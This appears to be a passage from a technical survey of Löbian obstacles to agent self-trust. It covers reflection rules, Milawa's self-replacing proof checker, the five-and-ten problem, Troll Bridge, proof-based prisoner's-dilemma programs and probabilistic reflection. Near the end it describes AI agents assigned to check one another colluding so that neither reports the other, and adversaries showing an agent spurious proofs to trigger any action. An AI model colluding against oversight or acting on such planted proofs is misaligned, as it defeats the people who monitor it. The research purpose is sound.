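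An untrusted suggester could offer the successor a machine of this kind for any such sentence that the successor's theory proves. A parent that wants a guarantee against every possible suggester must therefore prove that all these theorems are true, which amounts to proving that the theory is 2-consistent. In an endless line that starts from a sound theory, some parent cannot prove this about its successor's theory. A parent that knows more about the suggester, or about the particular machines on offer, may not need to prove as much.

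Two logicians, Montalbán and Shavrukov, independently asked whether a chain for 2-consistency exists if the program that lists it may consult an oracle, an imaginary device that solves the halting problem. Łełyk and Walsh found that the answer depends on how a formula describes the chain:

- If the formula picks out the axioms of each theory directly, a chain exists that such a program can list.
- If the formula picks out, for each n, a program that prints the axioms of Tₙ, one oracle is not enough. A chain does exist for a program with a stronger oracle, which solves the halting problem for programs that use the first one.

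These chains would not help the controller. In them, Tₙ proves that whatever theory the formula describes at place n + 1 is 2-consistent. A parent that reads its successor's code sees a particular list of axioms, and would have to prove that the formula describes this list. Suppose every parent in the line could do so. The controller's world is computable, so a program could simulate it and list the successors' theories in order. Those theories would form a chain of the kind that Pakhomov and Walsh rule out.

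For some goals, even an uncomputable chain is impossible. Suppose a sensor reports a whole number at each step, with no upper limit, and the goal is "whatever infinite sequence of readings arrives, the button eventually goes down". Logicians call statements like this, which quantify over all infinite sequences and not just over numbers or moments, Π¹₁. A theory is Π¹₁-sound if all its Π¹₁ theorems are true. Pakhomov and Walsh prove that there is no endless chain of Π¹₁-sound theories, computable or not, in which each theory proves that the next is Π¹₁-sound. The result applies to theories that contain ACA₀, a system for numbers and sets of numbers that proves the same arithmetical sentences as PA. If each parent has to prove that its successor's theory is Π¹₁-sound, the line must end after finitely many generations.

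## May an agent act on a proof that a proof exists?

Christiano and Fallenstein's chain gives each successor a slightly weaker theory. A designer could instead keep the same theory and relax the rule for acting. The parent with the two registers could prove that its successor writes only provably good pairs, but not that those pairs are good. An agent that may act on a proof that a pair is provably good does not need to prove that the pair is good.

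In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, Weaver considers the idea that whenever a sentence licenses an action, the statement that the sentence is provable licenses it too. He gives two cases where this seems reasonable. In one, an agent programs an assistant to prove theorems in T, and the assistant reports that it has proved φ. Under the strict rule, which requires a proof of φ itself, the agent must fetch the proof and check it line by line, although it already knows the check will succeed. In the other, the agent has a short proof that a certain program would print a proof of φ, but the printout would be astronomically long.

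### A rule is weaker than an axiom

Reflection can be an axiom, □φ → φ, or a rule that lets an agent accept φ once it has proved □φ. Löb's proof needs the axiom, because it uses reflection at a point where □φ follows only from a supposition. The rule doesn't apply there, since □φ is not yet a theorem.

If T is 1-consistent, meaning that all its existential theorems are true, the rule adds no theorems. Suppose T proves □φ. Since □φ is existential, it is true, which means T proves φ. The same argument removes any number of boxes.

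T generally cannot prove □□φ → □φ, "if it is provable that φ is provable, then φ is provable". This implication is the reflection principle for the sentence □φ, so by Löb's theorem T proves it only if T proves □φ. A designer who trusts T can infer □φ from □□φ, and φ from □φ, but an agent that reasons in T generally can't.

### Much shorter proofs

A rule that adds no theorems can still make proofs much shorter. Parikh's *Existence and feasibility in arithmetic* (1971) showed that the shortest proof of φ in PA can be far longer than the shortest proof of □φ. Buss's *Bounded Arithmetic, Proof Complexity and Two Papers of Parikh* reports that the gap can be as large as any primitive recursive function, a class that includes exponentials and towers of exponentials. Parikh extended the result to repeated boxes.

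Solovay (2007), in *Reflection Principles and Proof Speed-up*, gives a short argument for a gap of this kind. He was answering Rob Arthan, who had asked whether reflection rules can speed up proofs and mentioned that the proof assistant Nuprl has one. Let J(0) = 0, and let each later term be 2 to the power of the one before, which gives 0, 1, 2, 4, 16, 65,536 and so on. The next term, J(6), already has almost 20,000 digits. Let Φ be the sentence "Φ has no proof in PA with a code below J(1000)". PA can reason as follows:

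1. If Φ has a proof with a code below J(1000), then PA proves Φ.
2. If it has none, PA can confirm this by checking every number below J(1000), and that calculation yields a proof of Φ.
3. So PA proves Φ in either case.

This is a proof of □Φ, and Solovay puts its code below J(10). But Φ has no proof with a code below J(1000). If it did, PA could prove that such a proof exists and so refute Φ, which would make PA inconsistent. The argument for □Φ takes three lines, but any proof of Φ would be too long for anyone to write out.

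### Consistency no longer protects the tank

Under the strict rule, a controller with a consistent theory never takes an action that makes the tank overflow. The relaxed rule does not guarantee this. PA*, the consistent theory with the false axiom that PA is inconsistent, proves that a proof of ⊥ exists, and therefore that a proof of every sentence exists. If S is the sentence "the tank never overflows", then PA* proves □(b → S) for every action b, so the controller may open the inlet and leave it open. The earlier theorem about the tank does not apply because □(b → S) is existential, even though S is universal.

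The designer must therefore assume that T is 1-consistent, which is enough for any number of boxes. The strict rule already needed this assumption for the button goal. For the tank, the assumption is stronger than the one the strict rule needed, and a failed search for contradictions is no evidence for it.

### Counting the boxes

Accepting □(b → S) in place of b → S does not help a parent that wants to build a successor. Since the rule adds no theorems, T can prove □(build → S) only if it also proves build → S, which the Löbian obstacle prevents. The box has to go around the goal alone, so that the parent may take action b if T proves b → □S.

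Suppose that the successor follows the strict rule and uses T. If it has found nothing better by step 20, it shuts the inlet for good, which T proves safe. The parent can then reason in T:

1. The successor takes some action b′ for which T proves b′ → S.
2. A finite record shows the successor taking b′, so T also proves b′.
3. T therefore proves S, which means that □S holds.

This gives the parent a proof of build → □S, so it may build the successor. The decision is safe if T is 1-consistent. Once the parent has built the successor, T can prove that it did, so T proves □S and therefore S.

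Without the deadline at step 20, the successor might never act. The inlet would then stay shut and S would be true, but T might have no proof of S. The parent could conclude only "S or □S". Weaver discusses sentences of this form, in a version Cameron Freer suggested to him. Either half should be enough to justify the action, but T may be unable to prove either half, so an agent that looks only for a proof of S or a proof of □S has to refuse.

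A similar gap appears with the valve program that floods the tank if it finds a contradiction in T. T proves that each step is provably safe, but it does not prove S, or even □S. It would be unsafe for an agent to avoid both problems by deleting every box from a sentence before deciding. PA proves "if PA proves its own consistency, then PA proves 0 = 1". Without the boxes, this becomes "if PA is consistent, then 0 = 1", which amounts to the false claim that PA is inconsistent.

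Suppose that the successor also accepts one box. The three steps then give the parent □□S, so the parent must accept two. The number of boxes accepted falls by one with each generation until the line ends, as with the layers of assertibility in Weaver's system. Every agent still uses the same T and loses no mathematical strength.

A rule that lets every agent accept any number of boxes fails to tile. Under this rule, an agent may take b if, for some n, T proves that b leads to S with n boxes in front of it. The parent can prove that if the successor acts, S is provable with some number of boxes. But to build the successor, the parent needs a proof for a particular number, and the successor's code doesn't determine one. The parent also can't reduce the unknown number of boxes to one, because that would require □□φ → □φ.

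*Naturalistic trust among AIs*, a post written during the MIRI workshop of December 2013, illustrates the problem with a theorem prover that displays a lemma on a screen. An agent can use the lemma if the prover also displays the number of boxes, but not otherwise. If a prover takes the lemma from another prover that shows 1584 boxes, it must show at least 1585.

The post argues that the agent may be right to refuse a lemma without a number. It describes a mathematician who accepts a theorem because her thesis advisor has proved it. The advisor's proof is that her own advisor had proved it, and so on back through an infinite past. Everyone in the chain has checked that the previous person reasons correctly, but nobody has proved the theorem. A number that falls at each step back rules this out, because the chain must reach someone with an actual proof. The parable resembles the procrastination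 paradox, except that each person relies on an earlier one instead of a later one.

A designer could add "for some n, S is provable with n boxes" to the list of acceptable conclusions. But if a successor used the longer list, its parent could conclude only that T proves that sentence, and this conclusion is not on the list. A rule that accepted every conclusion T proves it accepts would end the regress, but by Löb's theorem it would permit every action.

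### Inside and outside the agent

The two-rule agent described earlier does not need to count boxes, because only actions outside itself require a proof that the goal will be met. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff objected that an agent is part of the world and should not treat its own code differently from the rest of it.

A comment under *Naturalistic trust among AIs* shows that the boundary between an agent's own reasoning and external evidence is unclear even for the agent's memory. A program on a laptop proves X, saves the note "a proof of X exists" and shuts down. After a restart it reads the note. The note may count as the program's own reasoning, but it could have been written by another copy of the program or by a person who wanted to deceive it. The program has to prove X again if it treats the note as external, but if it treats the note as internal, anyone with access to the disk can control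 what it believes.

### A theorem prover that replaces its own checker

The boundary is easier to draw for a program whose only important output is a list of theorems. Milawa, a theorem prover developed by Jared Davis, starts with a simple proof checker and can replace it with a more powerful one. *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound* (Davis and Myreen, 2015) explains how the replacement works and proves that it is safe.

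The original checker accepts only proofs that spell out every basic step. One basic rule, for example, gives "not A, or A". Another combines this with "A or B" to give "B or A". A more powerful checker can swap the two halves in one step. Before Milawa installs such a checker, the current one must have accepted a proof of the "fidelity claim":

> Whenever the new checker accepts a proof of φ, some proof of φ exists that the original checker would accept.

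The claim concludes that φ is provable, not that φ holds. In his thesis defence slides, *A Self-Verifying Theorem Prover*, Davis (2009) notes that the method avoids the statement "I never lie". Fallenstein and Kumar needed a large cardinal for their principle in HOL4 because it concludes that φ holds.

To prove the fidelity claim, Davis wrote a function for each new kind of step that expands it into basic steps. He then proved that the result always has the right conclusion and passes the original checker. Milawa does not have to carry out the expansion when it checks a later proof because, as Moore explains in *Milawa*, Davis has proved that the full proof exists. Milawa thus uses reflection as a rule, adding φ to its list of theorems once it establishes that a basic proof of φ exists.

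Milawa goes through eleven levels of checker in this way, and the last accepts a whole sequence of proof-finding tactics as a single step. Davis and Myreen measured the effect on one theorem, about the part of Milawa that evaluates expressions. Sizes are in millions of ordered pairs, from which Milawa builds its data.

| Level of checker | Size of the proof | Time to check it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Construction failed with over 25 GB of memory allocated | None |
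| 2 | 8,289 | 8.7 hours |
| 7 | 222 | 31 minutes |
| 11 | 27 | 2.7 minutes |

These savings are tiny compared with Parikh's, but they come from an ordinary theorem about software. They also made the later levels possible, because a basic proof covering all the tactics at once would have been too large to construct. The proof that level 2 is faithful takes up 1.7 GB on disk, even though that level's new rules are simple.

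Davis and Myreen used HOL4 to prove that Milawa never accepts a formula that is false under the intended meaning of its logic, whichever checkers a user installs. The theorem covers the logic, the 1,700 lines of source code in Milawa's core, and the machine code of Jitawa, a Lisp system they built to run Milawa. The theorem does not guarantee that Milawa will finish a proof, since Jitawa may run out of memory and stop with an error message.

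The guarantee depends on HOL4 being reliable and on the processor behaving as their model of its instructions predicts. They tested this model, but less extensively than the 32-bit version they derived it from. The guarantee also depends on a small C program allocating memory correctly and on standard routines reading input and writing output correctly.

The replacement step depends on the soundness of Milawa's logic. The fidelity claim has the form "for every accepted proof there is a basic proof", and a logic that is consistent but not 1-consistent could prove such a claim even if it is false. A logic like PA*, for example, would prove this claim for a checker that accepts everything.

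Milawa cannot prove in its own logic that every replacement it might make is safe. Let F be the fidelity claim for a checker that accepts every formula. A proof that every replacement is safe would also establish "if F is provable, then F". By Löb's theorem, Milawa could then prove F, install this checker, and accept "true equals false". Milawa therefore needs a separate proof for each new checker. Only the proof in HOL4 covers all possible replacements in advance.

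## What happens when the agent's own proof settles what it does?

So far, Löb's theorem has mostly blocked proofs that agents needed, but it can also supply proofs. Suppose a program searches for a proof of φ in T, and finding one leads it to do something that makes φ true. T can then prove □φ → φ from the program's code. By Löb's theorem, T also proves φ, so the program finds the proof and acts on it. Whether this turns out well depends on φ and on the action the program takes when it finds the proof.

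### The five-and-ten problem

An agent can take a $5 note or a $10 note, and it wants as much money as possible. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, show how an apparently reasonable agent ends up taking the five. The agent knows its own code and the code of its world, which simply pays out whichever note it takes. It searches for proofs of sentences of this form, where x and y are 0, 5 or 10:

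> If the agent takes the five, it gets x, and if it takes the ten, it gets y.

If it finds a proof of such a sentence with x greater than y, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten.

Since the ten pays more, one would expect the search to find nothing. But let P be the sentence "if the agent takes the five, it gets $5, and if it takes the ten, it gets $0". T can reason as follows:

1. Suppose that P is provable. The agent then finds a proof that favours the five, and takes the five.
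2. It gets $5, so the first half of P is true.
3. It does not take the ten. The second half of P is therefore a conditional with a false "if" part, which makes it true as well.

So T proves □P → P, and by Löb's theorem it proves P. The agent takes the five because it has proved that the ten is worthless. Demski and Garrabrant call this kind of proof spurious.

Everything T has proved is true. In logic, "if the agent takes the ten, it gets $0" means only that either the agent doesn't take the ten or it gets $0. The agent takes the five, so the sentence is true, and so is "if the agent takes the ten, it gets a million dollars". T also proves that if the agent takes the ten, it gets $10, because this follows directly from the world's code. Together, the $0 and $10 results imply that the agent does not take the ten, which is correct.

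The fault lies in the decision rule, which treats a logical "if" as a statement about what would happen if the agent acted differently. A more reliable theory or more time to search for proofs wouldn't help. In fact, an agent whose search stops too early to find the spurious proof gets the $10.

*Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* objects that the derivation uses "the agent proves P" to mean both that P has a proof in T and that the agent's search finds one. This is a fair criticism of the first step, because an agent with a time limit never finds the longer proofs. We can repair the step by letting the box mean "has a proof within the limit". A version of Löb's theorem for limited searches, discussed below, then gives the same result for any sufficiently large limit.

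Demski and Garrabrant admit that they "slightly cheated", because their agent takes the five when it finds a proof and the ten by default. An agent could instead take whichever note has the higher payoff in the first proof it finds about both. If it tries short proofs first, it soon proves the true payoffs from the world's code and takes the ten. But this works only if the true payoffs are easy to prove. If the world computes the payoff for the ten by a very long calculation, a proof of the true payoff may have to follow that calculation. A spurious proof can skip it, because it needs only the fact that the agent doesn't take the ten, so the agent may find that proof first.

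Another repair, known as the chicken rule, has the agent first look for a proof that it will not take a particular note. If it finds one, it takes that note at once. A consistent T then cannot prove that the agent leaves the ten. If it did, the agent would take the ten, T could prove this by calculation, and T would be inconsistent. P and the world's code together imply that the agent leaves the ten, so T no longer proves P.

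### Troll Bridge

The chicken rule doesn't help in Troll Bridge, a problem Sam Eisenstat analysed. An agent can reach its destination by crossing a bridge or wading through a stream. Crossing safely is worth 10, wading is worth 0, and being on the bridge when it collapses is worth −10. A troll destroys the bridge if the agent crosses and T is inconsistent. The agent looks for proofs about what each action is worth and takes the action with the highest value it can prove. T proves that wading is worth 0, so the agent crosses only if T proves that crossing is worth 10.

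Anyone who trusts T can see that the bridge is safe. But let B be the sentence "if the agent crosses, it gets −10". T can reason as follows:

1. Suppose that B is provable and the agent crosses.
2. The agent crosses only if T also proves "if the agent crosses, it gets 10". Combined with B, this means that T proves the agent does not cross.
3. A finite record shows the agent crossing, so T also proves that it does cross.
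4. T is therefore inconsistent, the troll destroys the bridge, and the agent gets −10.

This shows that if B is provable, then B is true. By Löb's theorem, T proves B, and the agent wades. The chicken rule only adds another possibility at step 2, that the agent crosses because T has proved that it won't, which leads to the same contradiction.

The tank controller faced a similar problem with the valve program that floods the tank if it finds a contradiction in T. T cannot prove that this program is safe, but T can prove that if the controller starts the program, the tank will overflow. The controller would start the program only if it had a proof that the tank stays safe, which amounts to a proof of Con(T). T would then have to be inconsistent, and the program would flood the tank. Like B, this theorem is true only because the controller never starts the program.

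People disagree about whether the agent at the bridge has made a mistake. In its defence, the bridge is safe only if T is consistent, which T cannot prove, so an agent that needs a proof has to wade. Theorem B also describes this agent correctly. An onlooker who knew its code and saw it step onto the bridge would be right to expect a collapse, because the agent would do so only if T were inconsistent.

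Critics accept the refusal but object to the reason for it. The agent refuses because it has proved that the bridge would collapse if it crossed, not because it is unsure, as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent. The onlooker reasons backwards from the crossing to its cause, but an agent that is still deciding needs to know what crossing would cause. Suppose a chess player sees that sacrificing her queen forces checkmate in four moves. She then reasons that only weak players put their queen in danger and that a weak player would miss the checkmate, so the sacrifice would fail. She rejects a winning move only because she treats making it as evidence that she plays badly.

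This dispute makes no practical difference to an agent that acts only on proofs, because even a better account of "what would happen if" would not give it a proof that the bridge is safe. The critics' point matters more for an agent that is allowed to take small risks, because if it were certain of a collapse, it could not weigh the odds of crossing safely.

Suppose instead that the troll holds the bridge up if and only if T proves that the bridge will hold. Then "the bridge will hold" is a Henkin sentence, so T proves it and the agent crosses safely.

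### FairBot

Two programs' choices can support each other in a similar way. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. With Critch's payoffs, each player earns 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 3 and the other earns nothing. Defecting earns a player 1 more whatever the other does, so standard game theory predicts that both will defect.

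The prediction can fail if the players are programs that read each other's code before choosing. For example, a program could cooperate only with exact copies of itself. A defector could never exploit it, but it would defect against an equivalent program written in another language. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies a more flexible program called FairBot, which cooperates if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects.

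When FairBot plays another FairBot, each seems to be waiting for the other to go first. Let A be "the first FairBot cooperates" and B be "the second FairBot cooperates". The two programs may be written quite differently. PA then proves each of these lines:

| Line | PA proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | □B → A and □A → B | the code of the two programs |
| 2 | □(A and B) → (□A and □B) | a proof of both contains a proof of each |
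| 3 | □(A and B) → (A and B) | from 1 and 2 |
| 4 | A and B | from 3 by Löb's theorem |

Both programs find their proofs and cooperate. Barasz and colleagues credit this result to Vladimir Slepnev.

Mutual defection would have been just as coherent, but the programs cooperate because cooperation is the action that a proof triggers. The reverse program, CupodBot, defects if it proves that its opponent defects, and otherwise cooperates. By the same argument, two copies of CupodBot defect against each other, although cooperation is their default.

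FairBot never cooperates with a defector if PA is sound. If the opponent always gives an answer, PA only needs to be consistent, because it can prove any defection by calculation, and that would contradict a proof that the opponent cooperates. A FairBot that used the unsound theory PA* could wrongly cooperate with an opponent that searches for a contradiction in PA and cooperates once it finds one, because PA* proves that this opponent cooperates when in fact it never answers.

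Yet Barasz and colleagues point out that a FairBot that uses PA* and one that uses PA together with Con(PA) still cooperate with each other. The two theories contradict each other about whether PA is consistent, but both contain PA, and the argument in the table requires only PA.

FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, which earns it 2 when defecting would earn it 3. To avoid this, Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PA cannot prove this about FairBot. FairBot defects against a constant defector because PA has no proof that the defector cooperates, and PA could prove that no such proof exists only if it could prove its own consistency. PrudentBot therefore uses PA with Con(PA) for this check. It cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself. *A Note on the Compatibility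 of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) adds that if PA were inconsistent, programs of this kind would cooperate with everyone, since they would find a proof of any statement.

### Searches with a limit

FairBot may search forever, so nobody could run it as described. Critch's version, FairBotₖ, looks only at proofs of at most k characters and defects if none of them shows that its opponent cooperates. He asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what two copies would do against each other. All of them either wrongly predicted that both searches would reach the limit without finding a proof or gave an invalid argument for cooperation.

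The answer follows from his parametric bounded version of Löb's theorem. Write □ₙφ for "φ has a proof of at most n characters", and let p(k) be a formula about a number k:

> If T proves "for every k, if □_f(k) p(k), then p(k)", then T proves p(k) for every k above some threshold.

The theorem requires that T can express every computable function, write a number k in about log k characters, and use abbreviations in proofs. Let E(n) be an upper bound on the number of characters T needs to prove that a given n-character proof exists. The limit f(k) must be computable and, for every constant c, must eventually exceed any fixed multiple of E(c log k).

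The proof follows Löb's, but tracks proof lengths. It uses a formula L(k) that is equivalent to "if L(k) has a proof of at most g(k) characters, then p(k)". The function g grows faster than log k, but slowly enough that E(g(k)) stays well below f(k). Every step of Löb's argument then fits within its limit once k is large enough, and T proves, with a single proof of fixed length, that L(k) holds for all large k. Applying this proof to a particular k adds only about log k characters, so the resulting proof of L(k) fits within g(k) when k is large enough. The condition in L(k) is then met, and p(k) follows.

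For two copies of FairBotₖ, p(k) is "they cooperate" and f(k) is k. If p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, each program finds the proof it needs and cooperates, so the theorem applies. Critch extends the result to different programs with different limits, provided that each program cooperates whenever it can prove that the other does, and that its search limit includes an allowance that grows fast enough with the length of the other's code.

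The two programs cooperate even if neither can causally affect the other. Suppose they run in separate rooms and print their answers at the same moment. Neither can collect 3 by printing "defect" while the other cooperates, because each cooperates only if it has proved that its opponent does. The five-and-ten agent went wrong by treating a logical connection as a causal one. An analysis of FairBot that considered only causes would make the opposite mistake of overlooking a logical connection that matters.

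Critch expected E(n) to grow in proportion to n in a well-designed proof system. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) instead proves that the work of checking is at most a polynomial of degree 16 in a particular system, PA with names for the two actions. This bound is enough because the argument applies it only to proofs whose length is roughly a power of log k. The proof assistant Lean has checked the results, in about 159,000 lines of code written mostly by AI models.

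Cooperation is therefore certain above some threshold, but nobody has calculated it. A requirement of exactly (log₂ k)¹⁶, for example, would stay below k only once k exceeded about 3 × 10³². The real threshold could be far lower, since the polynomial is only an upper bound. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) lists finding an explicit threshold as an open problem.

Duclaux and colleagues also settle what happens when FairBotₖ meets CupodBotₖ, which had been an open question. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere turns each program into the other and every proof in their system into another proof of the same length. The two programs must therefore choose opposite actions. FairBotₖ never cooperates with a defector, so it defects and CupodBotₖ cooperates. The argument holds for every k and does not use Löb's theorem.

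Other matches remain open because it is hard to prove that a search fails. For example, suppose a program searches for a proof of at most k characters that it will defect. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. If T is sound, it contains no such proof, so the program defects. T can prove that the search fails by checking every proof of up to k characters, but that proof must itself be longer than k characters, or the program would have found it.

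PrudentBot runs into this difficulty when its searches are limited, since it has to prove that its opponent's search for a proof fails. Whether that proof fits within the limit depends on how many characters T needs to prove that it has no contradiction of n characters or fewer. Nobody knows whether about n characters are enough. Two limited PrudentBots cooperate if the required proofs fit and defect otherwise.

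Mutual cooperation is not always desirable for the people who deploy the programs. Duclaux and colleagues are concerned with AI agents assigned to check one another, where cooperation may mean neither reports the other.

### Proofs that make a controller act, and proofs that make it refuse

Two further programs show when a self-fulfilling proof is dangerous. CIMCIC cooperates if it proves "if I cooperate, you cooperate", and DIMCID defects if it proves "if I cooperate, you defect". Duclaux and colleagues prove that CIMCIC never cooperates with a defector and that DIMCID, given a large enough search limit, defects against every opponent, including a program that always cooperates. The second result corrects a published example in which DIMCID cooperates with that program.

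DIMCID fails for the same reason as the five-and-ten agent. If T proves that DIMCID defects, then T also proves "if I cooperate, you defect", because the "if" part is false. DIMCID would then find this proof and defect. So DIMCID defects if T proves that it does, and by Löb's theorem T does prove it. CIMCIC avoids this because it acts on its proof by cooperating, which makes the "if" part true.

The tank controller's proof rule has the same form as CIMCIC. The controller takes an action b only after proving "if b, then the tank never overflows", and by taking b it makes the "if" part true. If T is consistent, the tank is safe whether or not the proof came from Löb's theorem.

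A rule that compares actions lacks this protection. Suppose the controller must open either the inlet, which would spill 5 litres, or the drain, which would spill nothing. It opens the drain unless it proves that the inlet spills less. As in the five-and-ten problem, T proves "if the controller opens the inlet, 5 litres spill, and if it opens the drain, 10 litres spill", so the controller opens the inlet. This spills 5 litres even though T is sound and the default was safe. Fallenstein and Soares's checker also compares an action with a fallback, but it compares expected utilities, which their design defines for each action whether or not the agent takes it. A conditional that is true only because the agent doesn't take the action therefore can't decide the comparison.

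An agent that does whatever it proves it will do is even easier to mislead. If a proof that the controller opens the inlet is enough to make it open the inlet, then by Löb's theorem such a proof exists. Casper (2020), in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, notes that this weakness can lead an agent to take any action, whether it finds the proof itself or an adversary shows it one. *pitfalls with proofs* also attributes the vulnerability to an agent's willingness to obey spurious proofs. An agent can protect itself by being ready to defy such a proof, as the chicken rule requires. Under the proof rule, the controller can ignore the proof, since a proof that it will open the inlet does not show that the tank is safe.

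Other self-fulfilling proofs only make the controller refuse an action. A designer might reverse the burden of proof and let the controller take an action b unless T proves "if b, then the tank overflows". If T proves this, the controller doesn't take b, so the sentence is true. By Löb's theorem, T does prove it, so the controller refuses b even if b is harmless. With a short search limit, the controller might miss this proof, but it might also miss a proof that b really is dangerous.

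As before, refusing is safe only if the default outcome is safe. If the inlet starts open, T proves that shutting it would make the tank overflow, so the controller leaves it open and the tank overflows.

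## Do agents that use probabilities or tests escape the problem?

An agent that acts on probabilities or test results can accept a small risk, which the proof rule never allows. But it may still have to reason about its own later judgements, and sentences that refer to themselves cause trouble for probabilities as well as proofs.

### Knowing one's own probabilities, almost exactly

By Tarski's theorem, no arithmetical formula expresses arithmetical truth. Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found that probability is less restricted, a result that MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) describes as a "loophole" in the theorem. They add to a theory's language a symbol P for the probability that the system itself gives to a sentence. They then prove that some coherent assignment of probabilities obeys this principle for all fractions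 a and b:

> If a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

"Coherent" means that the probabilities fit together logically. For example, theorems get probability 1, and P(φ) is the sum of P(φ and ψ) and P(φ and not ψ). If P(φ) is 0.42, the system is certain that P(φ) lies between 0.41 and 0.43, and between any closer limits on either side of 0.42, but it need not be certain that P(φ) is exactly 0.42.

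That small remaining doubt prevents a contradiction. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* illustrates this with a sentence, Q, that reads "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%."

1. Suppose that P(Q) is below 0.3. The system is then certain that it is below 0.3, which is what Q states. So P(Q) is 1, a contradiction.
2. Suppose that P(Q) is above 0.3. The system is then certain of this too, so it is certain that Q is false. P(Q) is therefore 0, again a contradiction.
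3. So P(Q) is exactly 0.3. The principle does not tell the system whether P(Q) is slightly below 0.3, and the system gives that possibility a probability of 30%.

Seen from outside the system, Q is false, because 0.3 is not less than 0.3. The system gives probability 1 to "P(Q) is within 1/10 of 0.3", to "P(Q) is within 1/100 of 0.3" and so on, but not to the single statement that combines them all. Similarly, T proves for each number separately that the number does not code a proof of 2 + 2 = 5, but it does not prove the single statement that no number does.

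A designer might try to close this gap by requiring the probability of "for every n, φ(n)" to be the limit of the probabilities of φ(0), of "φ(0) and φ(1)", and so on. Logicians call this Gaifman's condition. The condition would make the system certain that P(Q) is exactly 0.3, so the contradiction would return. It also forces the system to give every arithmetical truth probability 1 and every arithmetical falsehood probability 0. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) uses Tarski's theorem to show that no arithmetical formula can define such probabilities.

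Some logicians have considered a simpler form of self-trust, the principle that every theorem of a system S has probability 1. It resembles a reflection principle, but *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) suggests that one should be able to add it to a reasonable S without contradiction, because probability 1 does not imply truth. As with Weaver's "assertible", which avoids contradiction in the same way, an agent would need a rule that lets it act on the weaker conclusion that a statement has probability 1.

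Christiano and his co-authors' system has two drawbacks for a parent that wants to build a successor. First, their proof uses a fixed-point theorem, which shows that a suitable probability assignment exists but gives no way to compute one. Second, a later result shows that any coherent assignment that obeys the principle must give probability 0 to the general statement "P is coherent and obeys the principle". The system therefore assigns probability 1 to a false statement about itself, much as every theory in Herreshoff's chain proves that ZF is inconsistent.

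### The button again

Fallenstein found that the procrastination paradox, in which every agent leaves a button for a later one to press, also affects this system, and wrote a brief report on it, "Procrastination in probabilistic logic". Fallenstein and Soares say the problem arises "in almost the same form" as in systems based on proofs.

To see how this can happen, suppose an agent can look up the system's probabilities. It presses the button if the probability that someone presses it later is below 99%, and otherwise it waits and faces the same choice at the next step. Let Wₙ be the statement "someone presses the button at step n or later".

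1. Suppose that P(Wₙ₊₁) is below 0.99. The system is certain of this, and its axioms include the agent's rule, so it is certain that the agent presses at step n. P(Wₙ) is therefore 1.
2. Suppose instead that P(Wₙ₊₁) is at least 0.99. If someone presses at step n + 1 or later, then someone presses at step n or later, so P(Wₙ) is also at least 0.99.

P(Wₙ) is at least 0.99 in both cases for every n, so the agent waits at every step and nobody ever presses the button. Raising the threshold to 99.9999% doesn't change this.

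*Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* obtains the same result without formal proofs. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about the output of programs, including programs that consult the oracle. Each agent must press if the oracle gives a probability below 1 that a later agent will. If the probability of a press at step n or later were below 1, the probability of a press after step n would be too. The agent at step n would then certainly press, which is a contradiction. The oracle must therefore always predict a later press with certainty, so no agent has to press.

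The five-and-ten problem also has a probabilistic version. A commenter on *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* considers a sentence G equivalent to "P(G) is less than 0.1". One option pays 10 if G is false and nothing if G is true, and the other always pays 5. P(G) is exactly 0.1, so G is false and the first option would pay 10. But an agent that takes the second option may assign probability 0 to taking the first. The reflection principle then puts no useful limit on how likely G would be if the agent took the first option. If the agent sets that probability above one half, it chooses the second option and gets only 5. Another commenter reported similar problems and concluded that the principle is too weak to guide such an agent.

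### Good odds and bad advice

A parent that can trust every probability its successor reports may still do badly if it accepts the successor's advice. Suppose the parent must choose between a certain $20 and a bet on a fair coin that pays $40 on heads and $10 on tails, an average of $25. The successor can see how the coin has landed and suggests the bet only on tails, saying that it is worth $25 on average. This is correct for someone who hasn't seen the coin, but a parent that accepts the bet for this reason gets $10 on tails and $20 on heads, an average of $15.

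Selection of this kind cannot make a true theorem false. If T is sound and proves "if I take the bet, I get at least $20", that statement is true whatever the suggester's reason for offering the bet. But the value of a bet depends on what the agent knows, and the fact that someone suggested it can be important information. Fallenstein and Soares's checker avoids this problem because its suggester has access only to the agent's observation, which the expected utilities already take into account.

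A parent therefore needs a stronger kind of trust. In the cases where the successor values an option at v dollars, the parent must expect that option to pay v dollars on average. A successor that meets this condition values the bet at $40 on heads and $10 on tails. If it takes the bet only on heads, the parent can expect $30 on average, which is more than it could expect from always taking the bet or always declining it.

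If the parent has this trust in the successor's estimates for every option, it loses nothing on average by letting the successor choose. This assumes that the successor pursues the parent's goal and that each option's payoff depends only on the choice, not on how the successor reaches it. Troll Bridge violates the second assumption because the troll reacts to a flaw in the agent's reasoning.

Questions of this type are part of current research on tiling, which includes *Understanding Trust*. The argument about the coin assumes that the parent trusts the successor's estimates but does not explain how the parent could come to trust them. Any such account has to supply that explanation.

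### Trust in a later version of oneself

Logical induction, a method from 2016, gives a program grounds for trusting its own later estimates. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and revises them every day as it finds more proofs. These probabilities act as prices in a market, where a share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true. A program is a logical inductor if, roughly, no trader with an efficient strategy and limited possible losses can make unlimited profits by trading at its prices.

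A computable program can meet this requirement. For example, if no efficient strategy can predict the digits of π, the inductor eventually assigns a probability of about 10% to "the nth digit of π is a 7" for large n. If it kept assigning 20%, a trader could repeatedly sell shares in these statements and profit as the digits became known.

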